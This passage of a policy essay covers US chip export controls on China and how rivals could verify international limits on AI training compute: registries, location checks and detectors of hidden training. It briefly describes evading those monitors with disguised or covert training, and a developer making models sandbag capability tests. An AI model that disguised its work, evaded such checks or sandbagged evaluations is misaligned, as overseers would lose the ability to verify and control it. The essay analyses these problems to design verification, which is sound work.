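The H200s in Hong Kong would have nearly matched Epoch AI's central estimate of everything smuggled through 2025. China's own restriction stopped these chips. Washington had agreed to sell H200s to ten Chinese companies, but Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*.

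### How did IFP's projection for 2026 turn out?

In October 2025 IFP projected how much compute the United States and China would each add in 2026. It assumed that American companies would produce chips equal to 6.89 million B300s, that three-quarters of them would go to American buyers, and that Chinese companies would make the equivalent of 167,000. If no American chips reached China, the American advantage would be

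(0.75 × 6.89 million) ÷ 167,000 ≈ 31

If smugglers took 4% of American production, as IFP estimated they had in 2024, China would gain another 276,000 and the advantage would fall to

(0.75 × 6.89 million) ÷ (167,000 + 276,000) ≈ 11.7

Alexander's figure of 10 for the same case is slightly too low. The other scenarios concern the B30A, a chip that Nvidia wanted to sell to China. It would have had half the computing power of a B300 at about half the price, so a buyer could have matched American data centres by connecting more chips.

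The last column of the table converts each ratio into a lead, at 3.25 months for each doubling. IFP's projection covers only the chips added in one year, so the United States would eventually have these leads only if the ratio lasted for years.

| IFP's scenario for 2026 | Compute added, US to China | Eventual lead from compute |
|---|---|---|
| No exports and no smuggling | 31 to 1 | 16 months |
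| No exports, usual smuggling | 11.2–11.7 to 1 | 11–12 months |
| Nvidia sells China its pre-2022 share | 3.3–4.0 to 1 | 6 months |
| China buys aggressively from Nvidia | 1.7–2.4 to 1 | 2.5–4 months |
| All American chip companies sell | From 1.6 to 1, to 1.1 to 1 in China's favour | 2 months at most |

The scenarios with large sales did not happen. The Trump administration never approved Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B30A, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. It did approve H200s, but in February Nvidia had a licence for only small amounts and no revenue from them, and in May it had yet to deliver any to the ten approved companies, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*.

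Adding 60,000 H200s to the smuggling scenario reduces the advantage only from 11.7 to 11.3. If Beijing had also let in the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, the advantage would have fallen to about 8.4.

IFP's assumptions about production have proved less accurate, though the errors partly cancel out. Huawei probably produced more in 2026 than IFP expected, but so did Nvidia, by about 40% on Epoch AI's later estimate. In a later report, IFP put the advantage without exports or smuggling at 21 to 49 times, depending on the number format used to measure Blackwell's speed. The projection also leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. If they made up a third of China's total, counting them would raise that total by half and reduce an advantage of 11.7 times to about 8.

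IFP also expected Beijing's restrictions on Nvidia chips to be short-lived, because Huawei could not meet Chinese demand. A year later Beijing was still keeping H200s out. Refusing the H200 did China relatively little harm while Chinese companies could rent better chips in Malaysia. The November rule makes refusing it more harmful, so Beijing's response will show more clearly how much China needs American chips.

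### Can Washington enforce its rules?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has about $50 million a year to spend on chip controls, according to Astral Codex Ten. Experts told its author, Scott Alexander, that this is too little to fix the gaps in the controls. In the Supermicro case alone, prosecutors accuse employees of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion, 50 times that budget. The indictment alleges that $510 million worth reached China between April and May 2025.

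Prosecutors also tend to act after the chips have gone, so a conviction can deter later smuggling but doesn't recover the chips. Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill* reports that the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and that the Justice Department now leads the case. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Megaspeed says it follows the law.

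The November rule shifts much of the checking to sellers. They must find out who uses a foreign data centre and who owns those customers, and they must treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. This should help an agency with few inspectors, but the rule doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, where a Chinese company could still rent chips.

The rule may also face a legal challenge. BIS had previously advised that export controls did not cover the sale of computing time, and it had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed new powers. Congress has not passed that bill, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) concludes that the rule appears to expand the agency's authority. BIS now says its 2023 rule already banned such rentals, although few companies had read it that way.

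The export controls have been short of political will as well as money. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the November rule, an unusual admission that the government was divided. Bessent had complained that the Commerce Department was slow to restrict certain Nvidia chips. A year earlier, Nvidia and the White House had persuaded Congress to drop the Gain AI Act, which would have given American customers priority in buying advanced chips.

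By early December 2026 Congress was close to passing three stricter measures as part of the annual defence bill:

- **The Chip Security Act** would require a way to check where advanced chips are, so that officials could notice when some went missing.
- **The AI Overwatch Act** would give Congress more say over chip exports. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that it would also bar sales of Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months.
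- **The Match Act** would press allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China, which matters because ASML still expected about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from there.

Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last committee chairman who needed to approve the measures did so on December 3. The defence bill still had to pass, but Congress has passed one every year for half a century. According to Eastland, the measures gained support after the Democrats won Congress in November and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, briefly resigned.

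In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the location-check requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could carry out such checks. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not confirm Foster's account. The bill would also accept inspections or statements from companies, so its effect would depend on which method officials chose.

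### Did the controls slow Chinese laboratories?

Chinese companies released capable models throughout these four years, and they trail the American frontier by months. They trained those models mainly on American chips, including smuggled ones and ones they had stockpiled before the controls. Critics take the models as proof that the controls failed. The models do show that some chips got past the controls, but they don't show that a laboratory can do without American chips.

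Prices are better evidence that the controls had an effect. Epoch AI reports that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. A lab that pays this premium gets half to two-thirds as much compute for its money. At 3.25 months per doubling, that sets it back two to three months, and it may still not find as many chips as it wants.

Investors also treated access to chips as valuable. The day after BIS released the November rule, shares in MiniMax and Z.ai fell by as much as 6.5% and 6.8%, while shares in SMIC rose by as much as 9%. Investors apparently expected the rule to hurt Chinese laboratories and help Chinese chip factories, so both sides of the debate can cite that day's trading as support.

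CSIS criticizes officials for never defining success, which lets analysts say the controls are working one month and failing the next. CSIS's own test is whether one Chinese laboratory can get enough chips for a large training run, and the controls failed to prevent that. Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggled compute is equivalent to more than six times the 100,000 chips used in the largest American training runs of 2025.

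But smuggled chips arrive in many separate batches. One dealer told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000. To use the chips for one project, Beijing would have to collect them from many owners, which it has not publicly tried to do so far.

Comparing two of IFP's scenarios gives a rough estimate of the controls' overall effect. If Nvidia sold China its old share of chips, the United States would eventually lead by about six months from compute alone. If exports were banned but smuggling continued at its usual rate, it would lead by about 11.5 months. The controls therefore add five or six months to the lead, or about half that if Chinese companies recover half of any lead by copying American models. That would usefully extend a seven-month lead, but it would not offset the slowdown of one or two years that Amodei wants.

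The estimate assumes that Chinese buyers would have bought freely if the US had let them, but the H200 episode makes that less certain. It also leaves out rented compute, so the controls probably achieved less than estimated before November 2026. The controls could achieve more if BIS can enforce the new rule.

### Can China make the controls too expensive?

China also has chokepoints. It dominates the processing of rare earths, 17 metallic elements used in products from magnets to fighter jets. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) reports that China also produces 99% of the world's primary gallium, used in some semiconductors, and about 80% of its natural graphite.

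In December 2024 China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in retaliation for Biden's latest chip controls. In April 2025 it restricted seven rare earths during the dispute over Trump's tariffs. That September BIS extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it. Ten days later Beijing restricted five more rare earths, for a total of 12. *Xi reignites tensions ahead of Trump meeting with dramatic curbs* (Liu, 2025) reports that foreign companies would also need Chinese permission to supply rare earths processed with Chinese technology. Chinese officials would review exports for use in advanced chips and military AI case by case.

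Trump and Xi agreed a truce in Busan at the end of October, and BIS suspended the ownership rule until November 10, 2026 (Swanson, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*, 2025). China suspended its newest controls in return. The Wire China's *The Chokepoint Race* (2025) attributes the delay of the ownership rule directly to China's rare-earth restrictions. NDTV Profit describes a tacit bargain that followed, in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions as long as China kept exporting minerals.

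The remote-access rule put that bargain at risk. China's commerce ministry said the rule violated the leaders' understanding, and it threatened countermeasures. But on November 24, eight days after BIS released the rule, Beijing extended its suspension of the minerals ban to January 27, 2027. Its pause on additional rare-earth controls also continues, until January 10. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, gives a plausible reason in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. She says Beijing sees Trump as its best hope of stopping further controls and does not want to drive him towards the hawks in his administration.

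China has kept the means to retaliate later. Its general licensing system and its ban on exports for the American military remain in force, Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund points out in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). In April 2026 the Chinese government adopted regulations that authorise countermeasures against foreign laws that apply outside the countries that passed them, according to The Straits Times' *How China has expanded its economic toolkit during its trade truce* (2026). Such regulations could subject an Asian data centre to conflicting American and Chinese laws.

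Trump said in November that the United States would have all the rare earths it needs within ten months, which implies that it doesn't have them yet. Until it does, Beijing can retaliate against each new chip control by restricting rare earth exports. This is a particular problem for a country that slows its own companies and relies on export controls to protect its lead. If China forced it to relax the controls, Chinese companies could buy more chips while its own companies were still held back. The country could respond by lifting its domestic limits, but only if it noticed the change in time.

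### Can someone oppose safety rules and still favour chip sales?

Alexander says some opponents of safety rules are inconsistent because they warn that regulation will make America lose the race, yet support selling China the chips it needs to compete. His main example is Sacks, who, according to the New York Times, questioned Washington's consensus that selling AI chips abroad would harm the United States.

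The difference in scale supports him. The safety laws he considered would delay progress by about three days. On IFP's figures, large sales of Blackwell chips would eventually have shortened the lead from compute by seven to nine months. Even the small H200 sales of autumn 2026 would shorten it by about five days if repeated every year, and the chips in Hong Kong would shorten it by another month and a half. Someone who believes that "every month counts", as Sacks said in June, should worry far more about chip sales than about SB 53.

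Sales to China can also take chips away from American companies. The Institute for Progress calculates that if the supply of high-bandwidth memory is fixed, every 100,000 H200s made for China could delay about 75,000 of the faster B200s. The January rule forbade exports that would reduce American supply, but officials can't easily tell which American order a shipment displaced.

Supporters of sales reply that Chinese dependence on American chips gives Washington leverage. If Chinese laboratories build on Nvidia's chips, they argue, Huawei gets fewer customers, and Washington can threaten to cut off the next generation of chips. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, said that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

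The reply has some force, but it depends on two conditions. The buyer must need regular new deliveries, because delivered chips keep working for years even if Washington blocks further sales. The buyer's government must also allow the dependence to develop. Beijing has told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips, and it requires chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from domestic suppliers. Huawei therefore keeps its customers even when Nvidia can sell. Since Huawei can't meet all of China's demand, IFP expects American sales to add to China's compute rather than replace Chinese chips.

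Renting chips to Chinese companies would give Washington more leverage than selling them, because a cloud company can disconnect a customer in a day and the chips stay outside China. The United States had this leverage while Chinese companies rented chips in Malaysia, but it has now used most of that leverage by restricting such rentals. It could still offer to restore access in exchange for limits on Chinese training, though nobody in the administration has publicly proposed this.

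Another defence of selling chips to China is that American controls push Chinese engineers to become more efficient. Alexander answers that strict safety rules should then make American engineers more efficient too, which opponents of regulation never claim. He sees the same inconsistency in the argument that a smaller American lead would make China less anxious to catch up, since anyone who accepts it can't also object to safety rules for shrinking the lead.

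The best defence of loosening export controls gives up the claim that the AI race is urgent. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* argues that the advantage the controls preserve must be weighed against other interests, such as American companies' share of the world market, and that badly designed controls have often backfired. Someone who expects AI to improve gradually over decades can consistently favour both chip sales and light regulation, but can't also argue that a safety rule is too dangerous because it would cause a few months' delay.

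The charge of inconsistency doesn't refute the arms-race argument. A person can consistently support strict export controls and oppose safety rules, or support both, as Amodei does.

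## Could rivals check each other's compute limits?

A limit that China also accepted would no longer be unilateral, but each government would need some way to check that the other was keeping to it. Barnett describes a regime for this. Governments ban training runs above a set number of FLOP, and then take four steps to make the ban checkable:

1. They count every new AI chip as it leaves the factory.
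2. They gather existing chips into declared data centres.
3. They check that nobody uses those chips for banned training.
4. They search for covert compute, meaning chips that nobody declared.

Companies could still run the models they already have. The regime also restricts research that would let a smaller training run produce an equally capable model.

Some of the tools exist and others are only designs. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 such tools on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". The table matches the most relevant ones to Barnett's steps.

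| Step | Usable now | Near-term | Needs research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count new chips | Trade records, monitoring of factories | A registry of individual chips | Identity marks in the silicon that nobody can copy |
| Gather existing chips | Inspections | Location checks by software | Location checks that withstand tampering |
| Check how they are used | Inspections; software that recognises training, if the operator cooperates | The same software against an operator who cheats; limits on links between chips | Meters on chips, secure attestation, proof of training |
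| Find covert compute | Power records and heat images, for large sites | Power monitoring that can single out AI | |

Ansari, a computing researcher at the University of Chester, based these ratings on published work and did not survey engineers, so chip companies or intelligence agencies may be further along than the ratings suggest. His main finding is that the tools a treaty most needs are generally the least mature, because a treaty has to withstand cheating by a state that owns the chips.

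### Counting and gathering the chips

New chips are the easiest to count, because so few factories make them. A registry would give each chip a number and record it at fabrication, testing, packaging and installation. If a chip went missing between two stages, inspectors would know where to start looking. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, judge that such tracking is technically feasible today. They also argue that, for now, a factory for frontier chips would be too large and complex to hide. They leave out politics, though, including whether China would open its chip factories to inspectors.

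Once a chip is installed, software can check roughly where it is. A trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within a thousandth of a second must be within about 150 kilometres of the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. Nvidia's H100 already contains secure hardware that could answer the challenges.

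Chips that companies bought before any registry existed are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. They expect that governments could trace most of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. But knowing who owns a chip is not enough to know which building it is in, and Epoch AI had located the sites of only 15% of the chips, although it was looking only for the largest data centres.

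Smuggled chips have no accurate paperwork, and Barnett expects that governments may refuse to declare chips in military data centres. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, therefore recommend tracking chips from production onwards, because inspectors can't count on finding every data centre that matters.

Inspectors also need to know that a declared site holds only what its owner declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggests checking the design of data centres, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, does for nuclear facilities. These checks could rule out hidden rooms full of chips, and cameras could show whether anyone moved or altered the declared chips.

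### Why training is easier to detect than inference

To produce an answer, a model passes each token forward through its parameters, which takes about 2 FLOP per parameter. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change and takes about 4 more. Together they give the rule of thumb that training takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Training therefore uses about three times as much energy as inference on the same number of tokens, and developers can't avoid this without giving up the step that improves the model.

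Training takes far more chips than inference, and those chips have to keep exchanging results. They alternate between calculating and communicating, and this pattern shows up in power use and network traffic.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested how well a computer program can recognise training from a chip's readings. They recorded nine readings, including power, temperature and memory use, once a second on nine types of Nvidia chip. They collected 1,404 runs of training, inference and unrelated work, and disguised the training in over 400 of them. Their program was right 98.2% of the time without seeing the AI model or its data. It caught at least 99.6% of disguised training that ran on several data-centre chips at once. It did worst against an opponent who had studied an earlier version, catching between 43% and 87% of unfamiliar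 disguises.

These are good results for a method that takes almost no resources to run. In April, Ansari had written that nobody had systematically tested such programs against deliberate evasion. But the largest machine in the experiment had only eight chips, and the program wrongly flagged about 3% of other work as training. It also works only if the operator cannot forge the readings, which requires tamper-resistant hardware that engineers have not yet built.

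If inspectors used sensors outside the chip, they would not have to trust the chip's own readings. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (September 2026) used physical measurements to distinguish AI workloads from other computing, and then training from inference. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026) measured the current drawn by an Nvidia H200, including in cases where someone had hidden training inside a declared inference job.

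*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) shows the limits of using power data to detect training. Three detection rules separated standard training from inference perfectly. But all three also flagged five other kinds of work as training at least 97% of the time, because the power use of that work rose and fell in the same rhythm as training. Two of the rules missed roughly half the cases of one less common form of training. So an alarm gives inspectors a reason to visit, but it doesn't prove a violation.

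Other tools would show what the chips were used for. One is attestation, in which secure hardware inside the chip signs a report on what the chip is running. Nvidia built the H100's version to protect cloud customers from one another. It wasn't designed to resist an owner with physical access, and Ansari notes that it could not yet cover a job spread over many chips.

In proof of training, the developer saves the model's parameters at intervals and logs the data used in between. An inspector picks one interval, repeats that part of the training on a computer both sides trust, and compares the results. If the declared jobs account for all of a data centre's chip time, no time is left for a secret job. Researchers have published designs for this, but nobody has shown that it is secure and affordable for a frontier training run.

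Meters that count FLOP on the chip itself would be the most direct check. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and another four years to get them into enough data centres. If work had begun in 2026, the meters would be in place by roughly 2032 to 2034. Governments can insist on such features because chipmaking is concentrated, but Ansari expects that concentration to weaken between 2032 and 2036. That leaves almost no time to spare, and it is far too late for the dangers that Amodei expects within a year.

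The meters would not need to be tamper-proof. A state with a specialised laboratory could open one chip and alter its circuits, but it could hardly do so to thousands. Ansari thinks the hardware should show traces of tampering, like the seals that nuclear inspectors use. He worries more about a state planting a weakness at the factory, which would affect every chip in a production run.

Governments can also switch the chips off and let the other side's inspectors confirm it, a crude method that already works. The owners would then lose the income from inference. AI Futures Project warns that an international pause without preparation might force each country to shut down most of its AI chips for a time. If engineers had already developed devices to monitor data-centre networks, and ways to modify data centres so that they can run models but not train them, customers could keep using existing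 AI. A deal is therefore possible without mature tools, but much more expensive.

### How many chips would a covert run need?

An H100 running at 40% of its rated speed does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, and six months is about 1.58 × 10^7 seconds. A secret run of 10^26 FLOP in that time would need

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 1.58 × 10^7) ≈ 16,000 chips

A cheat who could wait a year would need only 8,000 chips. The number also depends on the treaty's limit, and proposed limits differ by a factor of a thousand. Koopmanschap and Barten list two proposals, one by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and one by Anthony Aguirre, that would ban runs above 10^27 FLOP. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a limit of 10^25, and the draft agreement that Barnett builds on would set it at 10^24. The table assumes that each chip uses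 a kilowatt.

| Limit in FLOP | H100-class chips for a six-month run | Power | What the site would look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 160,000 | 160 MW | A very large data centre |
| 10^26 | 16,000 | 16 MW | A data centre with conspicuous cooling equipment |
| 10^25 | 1,600 | 1.6 MW | A building with the cooling plant of a hospital or hotel |
| 10^24 | 160 | 0.16 MW | Two shipping containers |

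Satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100s, because their cooling plants are unusually large for the size of the site. In the test behind this figure, an image-recognition program found every data centre above 10 MW and none below it. Koopmanschap and Barten admit that this is a single public study, and intelligence agencies may do better.

Electricity records help less because it is hard to tell data centres from other users. There are perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW in the world, but cryptocurrency mines and factories also draw steady power. At 0.1 MW, there are 10,000 to 30,000 data centres and millions of ordinary businesses that use about as much.

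These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a state did try, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude, inspectors could not rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. They consider the search for hidden clusters the weakest part of any compute agreement. China probably already has enough chips for such a cluster, since 16,000 chips is about 2.4% of Epoch AI's central estimate of the number smuggled in by the end of 2025.

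Builders, engineers and cooling companies would also know about a large secret project, and any of them might talk. Suppose a treaty's inspectors had five independent ways to find a hidden site, each with a 30% chance of success. The chance that at least one worked would be 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%. The true figure would be lower because real methods are not fully independent. A state that hides a site from satellites will also watch its staff.

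How much a hidden cluster matters depends on whether a treaty slows AI development or halts it. Sixteen thousand H100s are less than a sixth of what the largest American training runs used in 2025. A secret project of that size would have trouble overtaking declared developers if the treaty only slowed them, but under a complete halt it would be the only project still making progress.

If governments count every new chip, they need to search thoroughly for hidden sites only once, when the agreement begins, because those sites can't get more chips afterwards. But the chips at any site the search missed would become more useful every year as algorithms improved.

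### How quickly does a threshold wear out?

Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. After several years,

compute needed = compute needed today ÷ (yearly factor)^years

If the compute needed for a model falls by a factor of 3 each year, one that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 1/27 as much in three years. The table also includes Epoch AI's estimate, a factor of 6 each year.

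| Yearly factor | Reduction after three years | Compute then needed | Chips for a six-month run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 times | 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 590 |
| 6 | 216 times | 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP | 70 |
| 60 | 216,000 times | 4.6 × 10^20 FLOP | One, for two weeks |

The last row is hard to believe because the highest estimates apply to developers who learn from stronger models, and a working limit would stop the supply of those models. But even at the lowest rate, a training run that now needs a site visible to satellites would, within three years, fit in one too small for them to see. By then, a hidden stock of 16,000 chips could do work that takes 430,000 chips today.

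Regulators could keep lowering the limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that a panel of experts meet regularly and use capability tests to guide the changes. For instance, if a new model matched an old one's scores with a third of the compute, the panel could cut the limit to a third of its previous level. The EU AI Act already lets the European Commission update its threshold without passing a new law. But each cut would force inspectors to find and monitor smaller sites.

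Barnett concludes that restraint lasting more than a few months would probably require limits on research itself. States could track leading researchers and interview them about their work. Few people can advance the frontier, so others might notice if a government recruited them for a secret project. Tracking researchers would no longer help once AI could do the research, which is one reason Barnett wants restraint to begin before then.

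### Scattered training and heavy inference

A limit on the size of unmonitored clusters works only if the clusters can't easily combine. The draft agreement that Barnett builds on would monitor any cluster of more than 16 H100s. A cluster of 16 would need about five years to reach the 10^24 FLOP limit, but ten of them working together could reach it in six months.

Distributed training lets chips at separate sites train one model together, exchanging results rarely enough to use ordinary internet connections. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents this way. That is about a fortieth of the size of the largest Llama 3.1 model, and nobody knows whether the method can keep up with the frontier. If it can, several smaller, less conspicuous sites could replace one large one.

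Governments could respond by lowering the size limit for unmonitored clusters even further, limiting the clusters' memory, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. Barnett thinks a capable adversary might evade the traffic checks. Baker and colleagues point out that whistleblowers and chip records would still work, since neither depends on the size of the building.

Inference causes a different problem, because reasoning models give better answers when they run for longer, so a developer can gain capability without more training compute. Inspectors would already be watching the large clusters needed for heavy inference, but a few undeclared chips would be enough if a dangerous level of performance took only a little inference.

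Training and inference are also becoming harder to tell apart. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempted answers, which is itself inference, before the developer updates its parameters. As training includes more inference, its physical signature may become less distinct. Ansari finds that researchers have hardly begun to design ways to govern inference.

### Which limits could a treaty contain?

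Governments could probably check a ban on single-site runs above 10^27 FLOP with satellites, trade records and inspectors alone. They could check a 10^26 limit the same way with moderate confidence, but only for a year or so before better algorithms made the limit too generous. They could also check a complete shutdown of declared data centres, or a freeze on new chip factories, since these are large and take years to build.

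Rivals could check a limit of 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP only once the chip registry was in place, and even then hidden stocks would remain a risk. If inference were to continue in the same buildings, inspectors would either need tamper-resistant monitors, which are still years away, or have to be present all the time.

Many rules Americans have proposed for their own companies would be harder to check abroad. To enforce AI Futures Project's 5% research ration, inspectors would have to know who was using a model and why. They couldn't learn this by measuring power, because a chip draws the same amount whether the model is answering a customer or writing code for its own successor. The group thinks auditors embedded in American companies could tell the difference, but the auditors would need to see the work. An international version might require even more access, which a rival state may not grant.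 Amodei's 60-to-90-day wait before internal use would be hard to check for the same reason.

A cap on the rate of self-improvement is the hardest limit to check, because nobody has agreed on what to measure. A treaty could use scores on capability tests, but a developer might train its models to do badly on them. AI Futures Project thinks auditors could catch this by giving the model extra training on the tested tasks and reviewing how the developer had trained it. Even accurate scores would not show how much of the improvement came from AI and how much from the developer's staff.

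Barnett adds that researchers don't know how to measure whether a system is capable enough to set off dangerous AI development by itself. An earlier paper, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), lists about 400 open research questions, including which compute governments would need to monitor after a halt. For now, a treaty could restrain self-improvement only indirectly, by limiting the chips that automated researchers run on.

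## Does rivalry undermine or strengthen verification?

Better monitors would not help a compute treaty if China refused to let Americans install them or American companies refused to admit Chinese inspectors. How much access governments accept depends on how they see each other, and rivalry gives them reasons both to allow access and to refuse it.

Rivals have the most use for verification because they can't rely on trust. The United States has no treaty for counting Britain's missiles, because it doesn't fear them. Rivals also already pay for the satellites and spies that do much of the verifying. But rivalry increases the reward for cheating and gives each side reason to suspect that the other's inspectors are spies.

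### How much access is too much?

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, try to explain why rivals seldom agree to limit arms, even though arms races are expensive for both sides and a state can always prove that it is keeping to a limit by opening its territory to the other side. They argue that a deal requires monitoring that reveals enough to make cheating unattractive, but not so much that the monitoring side gains a military advantage and breaks the deal itself.

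They express the first test as an inequality. Leaving out the discount for future gains, it is

chance of being caught × value of the deal ≥ chance of success × prize − cost of cheating

The value of the deal is what the two sides together save by not racing. The prize is what a cheating side gains if its secret project succeeds. Success also exposes the cheating, so the chance of being caught includes the chance of success.

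Suppose, using invented numbers, that a secret project has a 10% chance of success in each period and costs 0.2, that the prize is 10, and that the deal is worth 4. The deal then holds if monitors have at least an 11% chance of detecting the project in each period before it succeeds.

| Change | Detection needed in each period |
|---|---|
| None | 11% |
| The prize doubles | 39% |
| The prize and the value of the deal both double | 14% |
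| The prize is four times as large | 94% |
| The prize is five times as large | No level is enough |

A fiercer rivalry needn't make a deal much harder to reach, as long as the downsides of racing grow in proportion. The belief that the winner takes everything is more damaging, because if both governments hold it, each will expect the other to cheat however good the monitoring is. Fear of losing control of AI helps, because it makes a deal that avoids the race more valuable.

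Iraq failed the second test. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations sent inspectors to confirm that Iraq had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on work by Gregory Koblentz, explain that it did so because the office that hid the weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, and the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as proof that he had something to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003.

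States also resist inspections to hide weakness. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships by treaty without inspectors, because the ships took years to build and spies could easily count them. They could not agree on limits for armies and air forces, which would have needed inspections. Britain refused inspections partly because they would have revealed how few military supplies it had, a shortage the head of its navy called the "bareness of the cupboard".

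Both sides have secrets of this kind about AI. China might not want to reveal how heavily its laboratories depend on smuggled chips, and American companies might not want to reveal how poorly they protect their models. An inspector who learns where a data centre gets its power and cooling would also know how to disable it.

Coe and Vaynman suggest three things that could ease the trade-off. The first is a neutral monitor that reports only whether a state is complying, though each side must trust that the other has not infiltrated it. The second is better sensors, which reduce the need for inspection visits. The third is openness, since outsiders can learn more about an open society without inspectors.

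Public information would probably help China more than the United States. Chinese officials can follow American AI through company reports, court cases and the press, while American officials would know much less about a secret Chinese state project. There was a similar imbalance in the Cold War, when Washington usually pressed for inspections and Moscow resisted them. But Chinese companies publish many models and papers, so for now the gap is smaller than it was with Soviet weapons.

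### Which technologies can rivals inspect?

Some technologies are much easier to inspect than others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) classified 24 weapons technologies by how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses and by how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Wide use matters because inspectors of a widespread technology see many secrets unrelated to the treaty.

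| | Few uses | Widespread |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since the 1970s: states agreed on limits, with various checks | Warships, aircraft, tanks: states often agreed, relying on intelligence or restricted visits |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: states accepted intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites since the 1970s, modern biotechnology: almost no agreements |

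Vaynman and Volpe call the last group the "dead zone", and their main example is anti-satellite weapons. The superpowers tried and failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban these weapons, even while they were working out how to inspect each other's missiles. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. The Soviets wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans would not let inspectors near their satellites.

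Nuclear power was different from AI compute because it had few uses. West Germany worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would steal its reactor technology, but a visit to a reactor would have revealed very little about the West German army. West Germany also benefited from proving that it was not building a bomb.

Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, they call proposals for an "IAEA for AI" fundamentally flawed, because inspectors would need to see algorithms, training data and plans for using the models. This is a strong objection to a treaty that bans military uses of AI. A compute limit is easier to verify, because inspectors need to know how many chips a state has and whether any are being used for a banned training run, whoever the model is for. Power readings can provide part of that information without revealing the model.

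Coe and Vaynman mention that the great powers could have taken a similar shortcut in the interwar years by banning all production of motor vehicles, so that inspectors wouldn't have had to tell army lorries from civilian ones. But the economic cost would have been enormous. A cap on every large training run also gives up civilian benefits to make checking simpler, and a stricter cap gives up more. Rules that depend on the purpose of the work, such as the 5% research ration, bring back the dead-zone problem.

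Inspecting a data centre, like inspecting a satellite, could reveal more secrets than inspecting a reactor. The same building may serve a bank, a hospital and an intelligence agency, so even an inspector who only counts chips could see things that their owners want to hide.

Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies instead of a treaty. Its members would keep military AI distinct from civilian AI, for example by using separate hardware or safety protocols. Companies might join to win government contracts or keep access to markets. This distinction could make later limits on weapons easier to check, but it wouldn't slow anyone's progress in AI.

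Another suggestion is to limit what states do with AI instead of what they own. Governments could notice an AI attack on a power grid without inspecting any data centre. But they could respond only after the damage was done, which is little help if the danger is an AI that nobody can bring back under control.

### What did the superpowers manage to check?

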